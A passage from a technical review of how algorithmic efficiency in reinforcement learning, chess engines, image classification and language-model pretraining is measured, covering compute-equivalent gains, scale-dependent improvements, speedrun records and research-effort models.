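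To measure algorithmic progress, a researcher would build this scale from the older algorithm, use it to find how much compute that algorithm needs to match the newer agent's score, and divide that by the compute the newer agent used. If the newer agent scores 15 in StarPilot after 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the older algorithm needs 10¹⁵ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. Hilton and colleagues studied PPO and a close variant rather than a series of algorithms from different years, so their work provides the method but no doubling time.

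The scale also stops at the best score the older family reached. If the newer agent scores higher, the researcher has to keep training the older networks or find a measure that extrapolates, such as the failure ratio in CoinRun. Zheng and colleagues similarly criticize intrinsic performance because it can't be used to predict how well an agent will do with more compute.

Differences in difficulty between tasks are less of a problem, because a compute saving is a ratio between two systems on the same task. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the simplest version of the digit task, but a constant factor like this cancels out of the ratio.

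### Predictable scaling since 2025

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) argues that value-based agents, the family that includes DQN, Rainbow and BBF, improve predictably with scale, contrary to what researchers had long believed. It identifies the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates per sample as the most important settings, and gives rules for how they depend on one another. Researchers can use these rules to choose settings for larger runs.

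Kielak raised the number of updates per sample 32-fold. If the effect of this number is predictable, researchers could measure how many samples each agent needs at several update rates and draw a curve of samples against compute. A newer agent that needs less of both than an older one is clearly more efficient, but one that needs fewer samples but not less compute may sit on the same curve as its predecessor. Researchers would have to run the older agents at more than one update rate, though they wouldn't have to redo every old experiment. Fu, Rybkin and others followed in 2026 with scaling laws for how value-based agents should divide their compute, according to Zheng and colleagues.

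Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied A2C, a 2016 algorithm that learns a policy directly, alongside predictions of reward. They compared raw scores with their single-player Elo ratings. In Starpilot, a curve for the raw score fitted smaller training runs well but predicted larger ones poorly. In Craftax, it didn't even fit the smaller runs. Curves for the ratings predicted larger runs much better in both games, so compute savings based on ratings are more trustworthy than those based on raw scores.

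Their largest Craftax run also shows that a record score can be a misleading measure of algorithmic progress. The run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, against a previous published best of 20.6%. It used a ten-year-old algorithm and 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. Someone tracking only the best score each year would count this as rapid progress, although most of the gain could have come from the extra experience and better settings.

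The smooth trend in Craftax also breaks down between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP, where a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one. At that stage, agents were switching from fighting enemies, which they had learned first, to entering a dungeon for larger rewards. Zheng and colleagues conclude that not every environment will have a scaling law. A conversion measured before such a change might be wrong after it.

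### Which published rates share a unit

Some published rates need no conversion. The comparisons in Go, Dota 2, image recognition and translation each measure the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't matter that one level is an Elo rating and another an accuracy. The rate for language-model pretraining is in the same unit because Ho and colleagues' equation already converts loss into compute.

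| Rates to compare | Shared unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Go or Dota 2 with image recognition, translation or language models | Training compute | The Dota 2 figure counts only network updates |
| Atari at DQN's level with the same supervised records | Training compute, approximately | Assumes that compute per frame stayed about constant |
| Atari with simulated control | Frames | The tasks and targets differ greatly |
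| Simulated control with supervised records | None | Compute per frame is missing |
| The change from SR-SPR to BBF with supervised records | None | Samples fell fivefold, but the change in total compute is missing |
| Growth in Atari scores with any efficiency rate | None | No curve links the scores to compute |
| Chess engines with any of the training records | None | The chess figures measure playing compute |

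Only Dorner's Atari trend at DQN's level can be converted into compute savings with reasonable confidence. The simulated control results come largely from agents that can reuse each sample many times, and OTRainbow shows that reuse alone can cut the number of samples needed tenfold. Dividing the doubling times for simulated control by a typical correction would be guesswork, because van Hasselt and Kielak each changed the same agent, and one change raised total compute while the other lowered it.

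Comparing sample efficiency in games with data efficiency in supervised learning doesn't easily get around this, even though a frame of experience resembles a training example. The ImageNet record can't be used to measure data efficiency because all of its networks trained on the same photographs, and the later ones only went through them fewer times. Language-model studies do estimate data efficiency separately, but only by fitting an equation in which it is hard to distinguish from other sources of progress.

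## Whether the gain depends on the compute scale and target level

Two methods have a single efficiency factor only if their performance curves are parallel. In the earlier invented example, the new method reaches a score of 60 with a fifth of the old one's 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose it also gains 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, while the old method gains 10. The compute saving then grows from fivefold at a target of 60 to 50-fold at 120, where the old method needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the new one about 2 × 10²⁴. If the methods appeared two years apart, the doubling time is about 10 months at the first target and 4 at the second. This difference comes from the choice of target alone, and it is as large as the one between the published rates for Atari and Go. Below a score of about 18, the old method needs less compute than the new one.

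The same thing happens with prediction loss when the old and new methods have different exponents, a₁ and a₂. If the new method trains with compute C, then

**compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)**

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is constant. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute, and researchers call the change a scale-dependent improvement.

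### Two matches between old and new chess engines

This problem arises in chess because developers design engines for the computers of their day. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed using two matches between an old engine and a new one to separate three sources of progress: bigger computers, better software, and software better suited to bigger computers.

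1. The old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. The new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to keep up.

In Christiano's illustration, the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old engine's compute. In the second match, the old engine needs 10,000 times as much compute as the new one. The 100-fold saving in the first match is progress that would have helped on the old computers. The other factor of 100 comes from software that makes better use of large computers. Most published rates fall between the two results, depending on the computer the tester used.

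The first match understates progress if developers have stopped working on chess for small computers. Christiano therefore wanted to use whichever modern engine plays best with little compute, even if a different one plays the second match. The new engine should have no more memory than the old machine. It should not use opening books, endgame tables or learned rules for judging positions if producing them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have obtained. Otherwise, the stored results of large computations would be mistaken for better ideas.

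Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run something close to the first match. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search and rated it in 10,000 simulated games against older engines and slower copies of itself. Hippke then used old speed tests to find which processors could have searched that many positions in a tournament game. At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8 played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Intel's 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, could run 70 million. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

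The advantage of modern software was at most two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. It was smaller on computers from the era of the 386, the 486's predecessor. Hippke attributes this to very slow machines being unable to do much with any algorithm.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* revises the 1994 date to 1997. Hippke used Stockfish's measured search speed on old processors instead of their general instruction rates, and found that Stockfish would need 1997 hardware to reach Kasparov's level. Ordinary PC engines reached that level only around 2006, so the gap is about ten years, rather than the roughly 15 suggested by the first version's graph. Hippke also thinks that adapting Stockfish 8 to old machines might gain another factor of a few.

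Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, does worse than conventional engines on slow machines. Hippke found that it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play at 3,000 Elo, roughly its level on a 200 MHz Pentium. Some older machines may not be able to run the network at all. Engines of this kind can beat conventional ones when they have plenty of compute, but a test on a 1990s PC would suggest that neural networks were a step backwards.

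The second match is harder to run with a very old engine. Hippke's attempt with Rebel 6 ended in 1,000 straight losses, and the 32-fold factor between Stockfish 3 and 13 covers only eight years and has no first-match result to compare it with. The Stockfish developers' estimates for versions 14 and 17 are more useful for judging the size of the effect. The factors are 6 in 10-second games and 16 in 60-second games, or 2.6 and 4 doublings, so the gain in the shorter games was roughly two-thirds of the gain in the longer ones, measured in doublings.

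The second factor may not exist if the old method stops improving, because no finite increase in compute would then close the gap. A commenter on Christiano's post gives a possible example from Go. KataGo, which uses a trained network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, while engines from before neural networks can't reach that level even on large clusters. But KataGo's network took a lot of compute to train, and Christiano wanted to exclude training compute from the comparison.

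*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) reports a similar crossed test outside games, comparing 20-year-old programs on new computers with modern programs on 20-year-old computers. The programs decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the software's gain came from adapting to larger machines.

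### Which language-model improvements grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, replacing one modern component with its older version and retraining the model. They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version of the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

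The gains were small. Moving a normalisation step to before each layer's main computation saved a factor of about 1.9, as did a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.4, a newer activation function 1.17, and a simpler formula for the normalisation step about 1.1. Newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5%.

Multiplying such results exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the model needed 1.3 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.4 times. They suggest that an old component works worse inside a modern design than it did in its original setting. Even including other studies' estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

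They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The older design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one word or piece at a time and was standard before the Transformer. To match the loss a modern Transformer reached with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute, and to match the loss it reached with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. In a revised version of the paper, the fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. A Transformer with the four older components has an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements barely changed the exponent.

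The gain from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and training text also depended on scale. The 2020 Kaplan rule put most extra compute into larger models, while the 2022 Chinchilla rule increased model size and text equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla rule's advantage first shrinks as compute grows, almost disappears, and then reaches nearly tenfold at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the largest models of 2025. A test at only one medium scale could therefore have missed the advantage.

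The total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extended to that scale. Switching to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling for a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the doublings in the total gain.

Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago came to a similar view with less direct evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). They report a combined gain of 3.5 times from three improvements on a 165-million-parameter model, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for the Transformer at large scale. The Transformer figure comes from the literature, and the team didn't test the same improvements at several scales. One of the three improvements, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so part of the 3.5 is probably a saving in time rather than in FLOP.

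### How much the extrapolation can bear

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP but drew conclusions about 10²³, five orders of magnitude above their largest run. The slopes could change over that range. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. An LSTM with a 26-fold disadvantage would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, so even the factor of 26 depends on extrapolating the LSTM trend beyond the experiments.

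Over such distances, small changes in slope have a large effect on the total gain. The revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper lowers the gain from 2012 to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 11 months. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and the lines keep their measured positions at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 485 and the doubling time rises to about 15 months. If the gap is 25% larger, the total rises to 35,860 and the doubling time falls to about 9 months. In every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

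The gap may also partly reflect tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, achieving the same drop by scaling up would take roughly eight times the compute, which is more than the entire gap between the two designs at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues used the better setting, but tuning other settings might narrow the gap further or change the slope.

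Translation provides a rough outside check on the fitted lines. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the lines give the Transformer an advantage of about 91 times at the compute its inventors used in 2017. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match Seq2Seq and 9 times less to match GNMT, both of which used LSTMs. The Seq2Seq figure is fairly close to 91, but the GNMT figure is far smaller even though GNMT translated better, presumably because GNMT was a much more refined system. The size of the gain therefore depends on which LSTM system the Transformer is compared with.

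Earlier scaling studies also disagree. As Gundlach and colleagues note, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, whereas Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 among several translation designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. There is good evidence that some improvements help more at larger scales, but the claim that these improvements account for about 90% of progress up to 10²³ FLOP is much less secure.

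### Progress at a fixed size

If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few inventions, progress at a constant scale should be slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. Forethought estimates that the gain would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and most of that still comes from the Transformer. The doubling time over those eight years would then be about 13 months instead of 7.

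*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 instead, which gives 1.58 times a year, or a doubling time of 18 months. The LSTM baseline was available in 2012, which favours the longer period, but the Transformer arrived as a single large jump in 2017, so the yearly rate depends on the period chosen.

Gundlach also measured progress at a fixed model size directly, using records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible, using the same data and eight graphics processors. Gundlach used AI coding tools to estimate the number of operations behind each record. The compute needed fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6-fold a year, halving about every 17 months.

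The contest only began in 2024, so its entrants achieved the whole reduction in about two years. Counting from GPT-2's release in 2019 is reasonable, since the starting point was a GPT-2-style recipe and entrants could borrow anything researchers had published since. But using two years instead of seven would give a doubling time of about 5 months.

The close match between 1.6 and 1.58 is mostly luck, because the 1.58 figure includes the switch to Transformers, while the contest started with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the period both records cover, Gundlach and colleagues' model predicts a gain of 2.85 times, while the contest implies 6.8 times. Gundlach suspects that some entries exploit the benchmark and that the earlier paper missed some inventions.

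None of the contest's improvements clearly grew with scale. Gains were similar for larger models and slightly bigger for small ones, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some of the tricks won't transfer. Gundlach calls the effects of such tricks scale-specific, and gives the example of a learning-rate adjustment that helps only at one model size. These tricks are similar to tuning an engine for fast games, and they would inflate a rate of progress measured on small models.

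Forethought cites evidence that some gains grow with compute and others may shrink. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a network's parameters for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Later studies put the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP or 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, and growing with compute. Filtering out poor training data may help less as compute increases and eventually do harm.

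### What games and language models have in common

In both chess and language modelling, the newer method's advantage tends to be larger at the scale its developers designed it for. The chess results concern compute used in play and the language-model results concern compute used in training, so the pattern can be compared across the two but the factors can't. The table lists the clearest cases alongside records from vision and reinforcement learning that have two targets.

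| Record | Doubling time at the smaller scale or easier target | Doubling time at the larger scale or harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 to 17 | 15 months (10-second games) | 9 to 10 months (60-second games) |
| LSTM to recent Transformers | 13 months (10¹⁸ FLOP) | 7 months (largest models of 2025) |
| Image classifiers | 16 months (AlexNet's accuracy) | 17 months (ResNet-50's accuracy) |
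| Atari, 57 games | 11 months (DQN's score) | 18 months (C51's score) |
| Hopper | 24 months (1,000 points) | 8 months (3,000 points) |

Only the first two rows compare the same methods at two scales. In the others, different systems set the records at each target and the periods differ, so the table can't show whether improvements in reinforcement learning depend on scale. The gain is larger at the higher target in one of the two reinforcement-learning rows and smaller in the other.

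Neither Dorner's Atari records nor Hernandez and Brown's Go comparison includes a test of the same algorithms at two compute scales. To test whether the eightfold saving from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero depends on scale, researchers would have to train both systems again with, for example, a hundredth of the compute and check whether the saving is still eightfold. Khatri and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms can change the slope of training curves in reinforcement learning for language models, but their result doesn't show whether the same is true for games.

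For Atari, the adaptation may be in the opposite direction from chess. Retuning alone greatly improved Rainbow's sample efficiency on the 26-game test, so part of the apparent progress there is adaptation to less experience. Running BBF and the original Rainbow for both 400,000 and 200 million frames per game would show how much of BBF's advantage remains in long runs. The test would also have to record compute, since BBF uses far more of it per frame.

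Anyone reporting a rate can make it much easier to compare by giving a few more numbers:

1. Name the two methods, their dates and the target, and say how much compute each needed to reach it.
2. Say which scale each method was tuned for, and retune both for the scale of the test where possible.
3. Repeat the comparison at a second scale, ideally at least ten times larger or smaller. If the factors differ, report both instead of an average.
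4. Mark the largest scale that the experiments reached for each method, and keep any extrapolated factor separate.

For the Transformer, this would mean reporting a 6.3-fold gain over a one-layer LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and a partly extrapolated 26-fold gain at a loss of 4.4. Reporting a single doubling time would omit the scale it depends on.

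## Why gains are fast at first and how they depend on research effort

A doubling time depends on the scale, the target and when the measurement starts. Every published record that covers three years or less has a doubling time of nine months or less, and these short records include the fastest results in reinforcement learning. If efficiency usually rises quickly on a new target and then slows, comparing a game's first year with ImageNet's first seven years will make reinforcement learning look faster even if it isn't. Two open competitions can be used to check for this pattern in supervised learning and pretraining, because entrants raced to reach a fixed level of performance and the organisers kept the results from the beginning.

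### DawnBench and the NanoGPT speedrun

DawnBench was a competition to train an image classifier to about 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as cheaply or as quickly as possible. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. They date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, but Dorner, who used the competition's results page, dates the drop to between October 2017 and September 2018. The cost therefore halved about every six weeks. Dorner adds that another of the first entries cost $1,113. Starting from that entry, the factor would be 88 and the halving time about seven weeks.

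The decline then slowed. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the cost fell only 2.5-fold over the next three or so years, to $5 in 2021, halving about every two years.

Much of the first year's fall in cost was not due to algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that the dollar figure also reflects cheaper hardware, cheaper cloud services and better use of each chip's capacity. When they counted only training operations, the number needed to reach nearly the same accuracy fell tenfold over four years. Entrants who aimed for speed instead of low cost achieved even larger gains in speed. One cut training time 808-fold, from 10 days and 4 hours to 18 minutes, while the cost fell only about ninefold.

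The NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28, has a longer and more detailed history. The contest measures time, but Gundlach estimates that almost all the time saved up to early 2026 came from doing fewer operations, and that everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the records up to February 2025, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later ones. The table gives a selection.

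| Date | Record time | Time per halving since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | 17 days |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 12 months |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | 20 days |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 3 months |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 24 months |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 7 months |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 2 months |

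The record fell 15-fold in the first eight months, which is a halving time of two months. It then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a blog post about the contest. A comment on the post says people had thought the contest was saturated. Up to July 2025, the speedrun followed the same course as DawnBench.

Progress sped up again with the last two records, which cut the time tenfold, from 67.6 seconds to 39.9 and then to 6.7. Between January 2025 and those records, dozens of improvements had cut it 3.2-fold, and none of them saved much more than 8%. Both records used tables of short word sequences. Brunborg's program uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow each sequence in the training data. The model receives the most likely next words as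 hints and learns how much weight to give them.

It is unclear how much of this last jump to count as algorithmic progress. The table covers 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 50 times as much text as the record-holding model of early 2025 trained on. Some passages in the test text, including lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, appear only one to five times in that collection, and the model probably never saw them in training. Its loss on these passages is 0.03 to 0.19 with the hints, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without them. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. Even so, the new method consults far more data and moves work onto other processors, so changes in running time no longer measure changes in training operations. Gundlach had recommended counting operations and samples instead of time as the runs became shorter.

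Even without Brunborg's record, progress in the speedrun didn't slow smoothly. Efficiency rose in bursts, each followed by a slower period, and a new idea could start another burst even when progress on a target seemed to be over.

### Why the first gains come quickly

The first system to reach a target is rarely efficient, since its developers mostly want it to work at all. The recipe that started the NanoGPT contest trained on 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 the record-holder needed 0.73 billion. Some of the early improvements were new, notably the Muon optimiser, which Jordan and colleagues credit with needing about a third fewer tokens than the standard optimiser. But many were techniques other researchers had already published, and one was an upgrade to a newer version of the software library. The first record after the starting recipe came nine days later and cut training time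 by 30%, using a retuned learning rate and a known way of encoding word order.

OpenAI Five was an extreme case of an inefficient first success, because its developers kept changing the agent while it trained. The choice of starting point can also be arbitrary. Of the two DawnBench entries at $2,323 and $1,113, starting from the more expensive one adds a full doubling to the recorded progress without any actual improvement.

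*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports a similar early gain in a new contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. The record time is 0.92 minutes, 81 times faster than the starting recipe.

A rise in attention can also speed up progress on a new target. No one improved the NanoGPT record for four months after June 2024, and then contributors set ten records in under seven weeks. In Atari, Dorner attributes the sudden gains from retuning Rainbow to renewed interest in learning from little experience rather than to a conceptual advance. More attention doesn't always speed up progress, though. The number of published results on simulated control rose in 2019, but Dorner saw no matching acceleration in sample efficiency.

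Selection bias makes the early gains look even larger. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks with heavy investment and general agreement that progress had been large, and they acknowledge that progress on such tasks may be unusually easy. They also cite a 2013 survey of algorithmic progress by Katja Grace, who advised readers to treat its estimates as optimistic because fast-moving problems attract more notice. Dorner chose popular benchmarks and warns that popularity probably correlates with sustained progress. In both reinforcement and supervised learning, researchers are also more likely to compare two systems if the newer one is strikingly better, and they don't publish doubling times for periods without progress, such as the four months in which the speedrun did not improve.

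The measured rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. From 4 October to 19 November 2024, the time needed to train a small language model halved every 20 days, faster than the 25 days that Hernandez and Brown report for Dota 2. From January to October 2025, it halved about every two years. Andrej Karpathy, whose training recipe was the contest's starting point, estimates that the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That 600-fold drop amounts to a halving every nine months, which is between the two contest rates, and part of it comes from cheaper hardware.

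Once a target is mature, a lot of work can produce little gain. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. The restriction matters, because in the main contest, where entrants can change almost everything except the text, the record fell more than tenfold later that year.

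### Stalls in Atari and the limits of extrapolation

Progress in reinforcement learning also alternates between bursts and stalls. Dorner suggests that progress on Atari stalled in 2016 because researchers had made most of the easy gains the year before, and that they needed a breakthrough, predicting reward distributions, to make more.

The lack of any gain on the full 57 games in 2020 is harder to interpret because researchers had moved on to other goals. Some had turned to the smaller 26-game test, and others were trying to reach human level on every game, which does little to raise the median score. When researchers leave a benchmark, its efficiency record stops improving even if further gains are possible.

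Sample efficiency also has a hard limit, because no agent can learn from less than one sample. On one of the image-based control tasks, in which a simulated two-legged body has to walk, the number of frames needed halved about every five months. Dorner calculates that this trend would reach a single frame within six and a half years. An agent can't learn to walk from one frame, so the trend has to slow well before then.

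Supervised learning has similar limits. EfficientNet needed four passes through the ImageNet photographs to match AlexNet, so cutting the number of passes to one would allow only two more doublings of efficiency. After that, a network would have to learn from part of the collection or use less compute per photograph. Nobody knows how low the compute for each task could go, and the speedrun shows how easily people can mistake a pause for a limit. But each limit applies only to a particular task and target, so reaching it would be little evidence of how fast efficiency could rise on a harder task.

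Dorner gives other reasons why the trends might change. Much of the recent gain may have come from tuning settings for sample efficiency, which brings diminishing returns and often doesn't carry over to new tasks. Progress could accelerate if companies started training robots in the real world, where samples cost money.

### Gains before the first success

All these records start when some system first reaches the target, so they miss any earlier gains. Hernandez and Brown argue that these earlier gains are usually the largest, because the ideas that make a first success feasible reduce compute far more than later refinements do. They say that if the comparison went back far enough, the baseline would be brute-force search and the reduction would be astronomical.

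"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" speculates that new capabilities such as AlexNet or the original AlphaGo might each represent a gain of 100-fold or more. On this view, the 44-fold saving in compute on ImageNet and the eightfold saving in Go are the later part of much larger gains.

This supports the claim that progress slows, since it adds an even faster period before the recorded one. It also makes the two kinds of learning harder to compare. If a field made most of its gain before the first success, its recorded doubling time could be long even though its total progress was large. Nobody knows whether Go or image recognition has the larger unmeasured gain.

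The argument's obvious weakness is that nobody runs the old methods at the required scale. Hernandez and Brown accept that the resulting factor may be huge but not very meaningful, and recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute instead. The factor also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Every successful program is an enormous improvement over random search, so that baseline can't be used to rank them.

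### The research-production law

Economists have a simple equation for how research effort turns into progress. Erdil and colleagues use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy:

**dA/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ · dt**

A is efficiency, I is research effort at a given moment, and dA/A is the proportional increase in efficiency over a short time dt. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The other two constants describe how research gets harder:

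- β measures how quickly progress becomes more difficult as efficiency rises. If β is zero, the thousandth improvement is as easy to find as the first.
- λ measures how well effort adds up at a given moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.

Integrating the equation from time t₁ to time t₂ gives

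**A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ · ∫ I^λ dt**

If effort is constant, the right-hand side grows steadily with time, so A^β rises by the same amount each month. When β = 1, efficiency also rises by the same amount each month. If going from 1 to 2 takes four months, going from 2 to 4 takes eight, because the increase is twice as large, and going from 4 to 8 takes sixteen. In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. With a β of 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last, and the doubling time stays constant only if β is zero.

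This alone could produce much of the gap between short and long records. AlphaZero was eight times as efficient as AlphaGo Zero after about a year. With constant effort and β = 1, efficiency would rise by another seven times the original level in each later year, reaching 43 times that level after six years, for an average doubling time of about 13 months. ImageNet's 44-fold gain over six years gives almost exactly the same doubling time. Extrapolating the fivefold Dota 2 saving to six years in the same way gives a doubling time of about 10 months instead of 25 days.

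The calculation shows that one law can produce both a very fast first year and an ordinary long-run rate, without any difference between reinforcement and supervised learning. The close match with ImageNet is a coincidence, however, and the calculation isn't a realistic history of Go. The same straight line, extended backwards, reaches zero efficiency less than two months before AlphaGo Zero, although people had been writing Go programs for decades.

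Efficiency can keep doubling at a constant rate if effort grows exponentially. It then settles at a growth rate of r times the growth rate of effort, where

**r = λ/β**

This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If cumulative effort doubles every 12 months and r is 1.5, efficiency doubles every 8 months. Once yearly effort stops growing, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think this rise was probably important in sustaining the pace they measured.

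### Estimates of the returns to effort

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and compare it with statistical fits of the law for several kinds of software. Their results below are for the domains closest to reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

| Domain | Efficiency data | Measure of effort | Fitted r | Naive r |
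|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | One 11-month doubling time, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers on reinforcement learning | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.7 |
| Computer vision | One 9-month doubling time, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers on both vision and deep learning | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.45 |
| Stockfish | 255 values based on ratings | Tests run per day | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |

The intervals for Atari and vision are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. The estimates of r were 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, with wide intervals for both.

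Stockfish has by far the best data, because a public platform records how many tests its developers run. A fit that allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives a β of about 0.48 and a λ of about 0.39. Erdil and colleagues found that including the number of tests improved the fit (p = 0.004), which is some evidence that research effort, measured this way, affects progress.

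The naive method of dividing growth rates is badly off here. Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The method works when both series have settled into steady exponential growth, or when λ is large. Under the fitted law, 23% annual growth in testing would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so most of the observed 55% would come from the early, faster part of the curve. Growth would then slow markedly, to a doubling time of nearly four years. The developers' tests of Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 show no such slowdown, with doubling times between 9 and 15 months up to 2024.

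Errors in the rule that converts Elo ratings into compute savings also affect the fitted value of r. By that rule, the self-play gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is equivalent to 82 times the compute, but Hippke's direct match gave 32 times. If the rule overstates the number of doublings in every gain by the same proportion, r falls from 0.83 to about 0.65. Using the conversion rate from games with eight times as much thinking time would raise r to about 1.1. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't account for either possibility.

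The fits for Atari and vision rest on very little data. The law has three unknown constants even without random variation, and each field supplies only one average doubling time. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from a broad prior distribution, which gave r a 90% range of 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single observation. The range narrowed a great deal, but this doesn't mean that they learned much about diminishing returns from the data. They set the prior's time scale using the naive growth calculation, which probably helps explain why both fitted values are so close to the naive ones. One data point is also not enough to test whether the law holds.

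### Why effort is hard to measure

The author counts include everyone who published on a broad subject, and most people who write about reinforcement learning aren't trying to make Atari agents learn from fewer frames. A narrower count would probably have grown faster, because a small new field starts from a low base. The naive values imply that the number of reinforcement learning authors doubled about every 18 months. If the number of people working on Atari sample efficiency doubled every 9 months, the naive r would fall from 1.7 to about 0.8.

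Measuring research effort by start-up investment can also push the estimate up. The figures that Hernandez and Brown report imply that investment doubled about every 29 months. Dividing that by vision's 9-month doubling time gives an r of about 3.2, more than twice the estimate from author counts. Start-up investment is a poor measure of research on image classifiers, but it is not obviously worse than counting authors.

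Author counts also leave out the computers researchers use for experiments, and they give a student's first paper the same weight as a year's work by a large company team. They exclude ideas from other fields too. For instance, better network designs from image recognition can help an Atari agent, but the count for reinforcement learning doesn't include their inventors.

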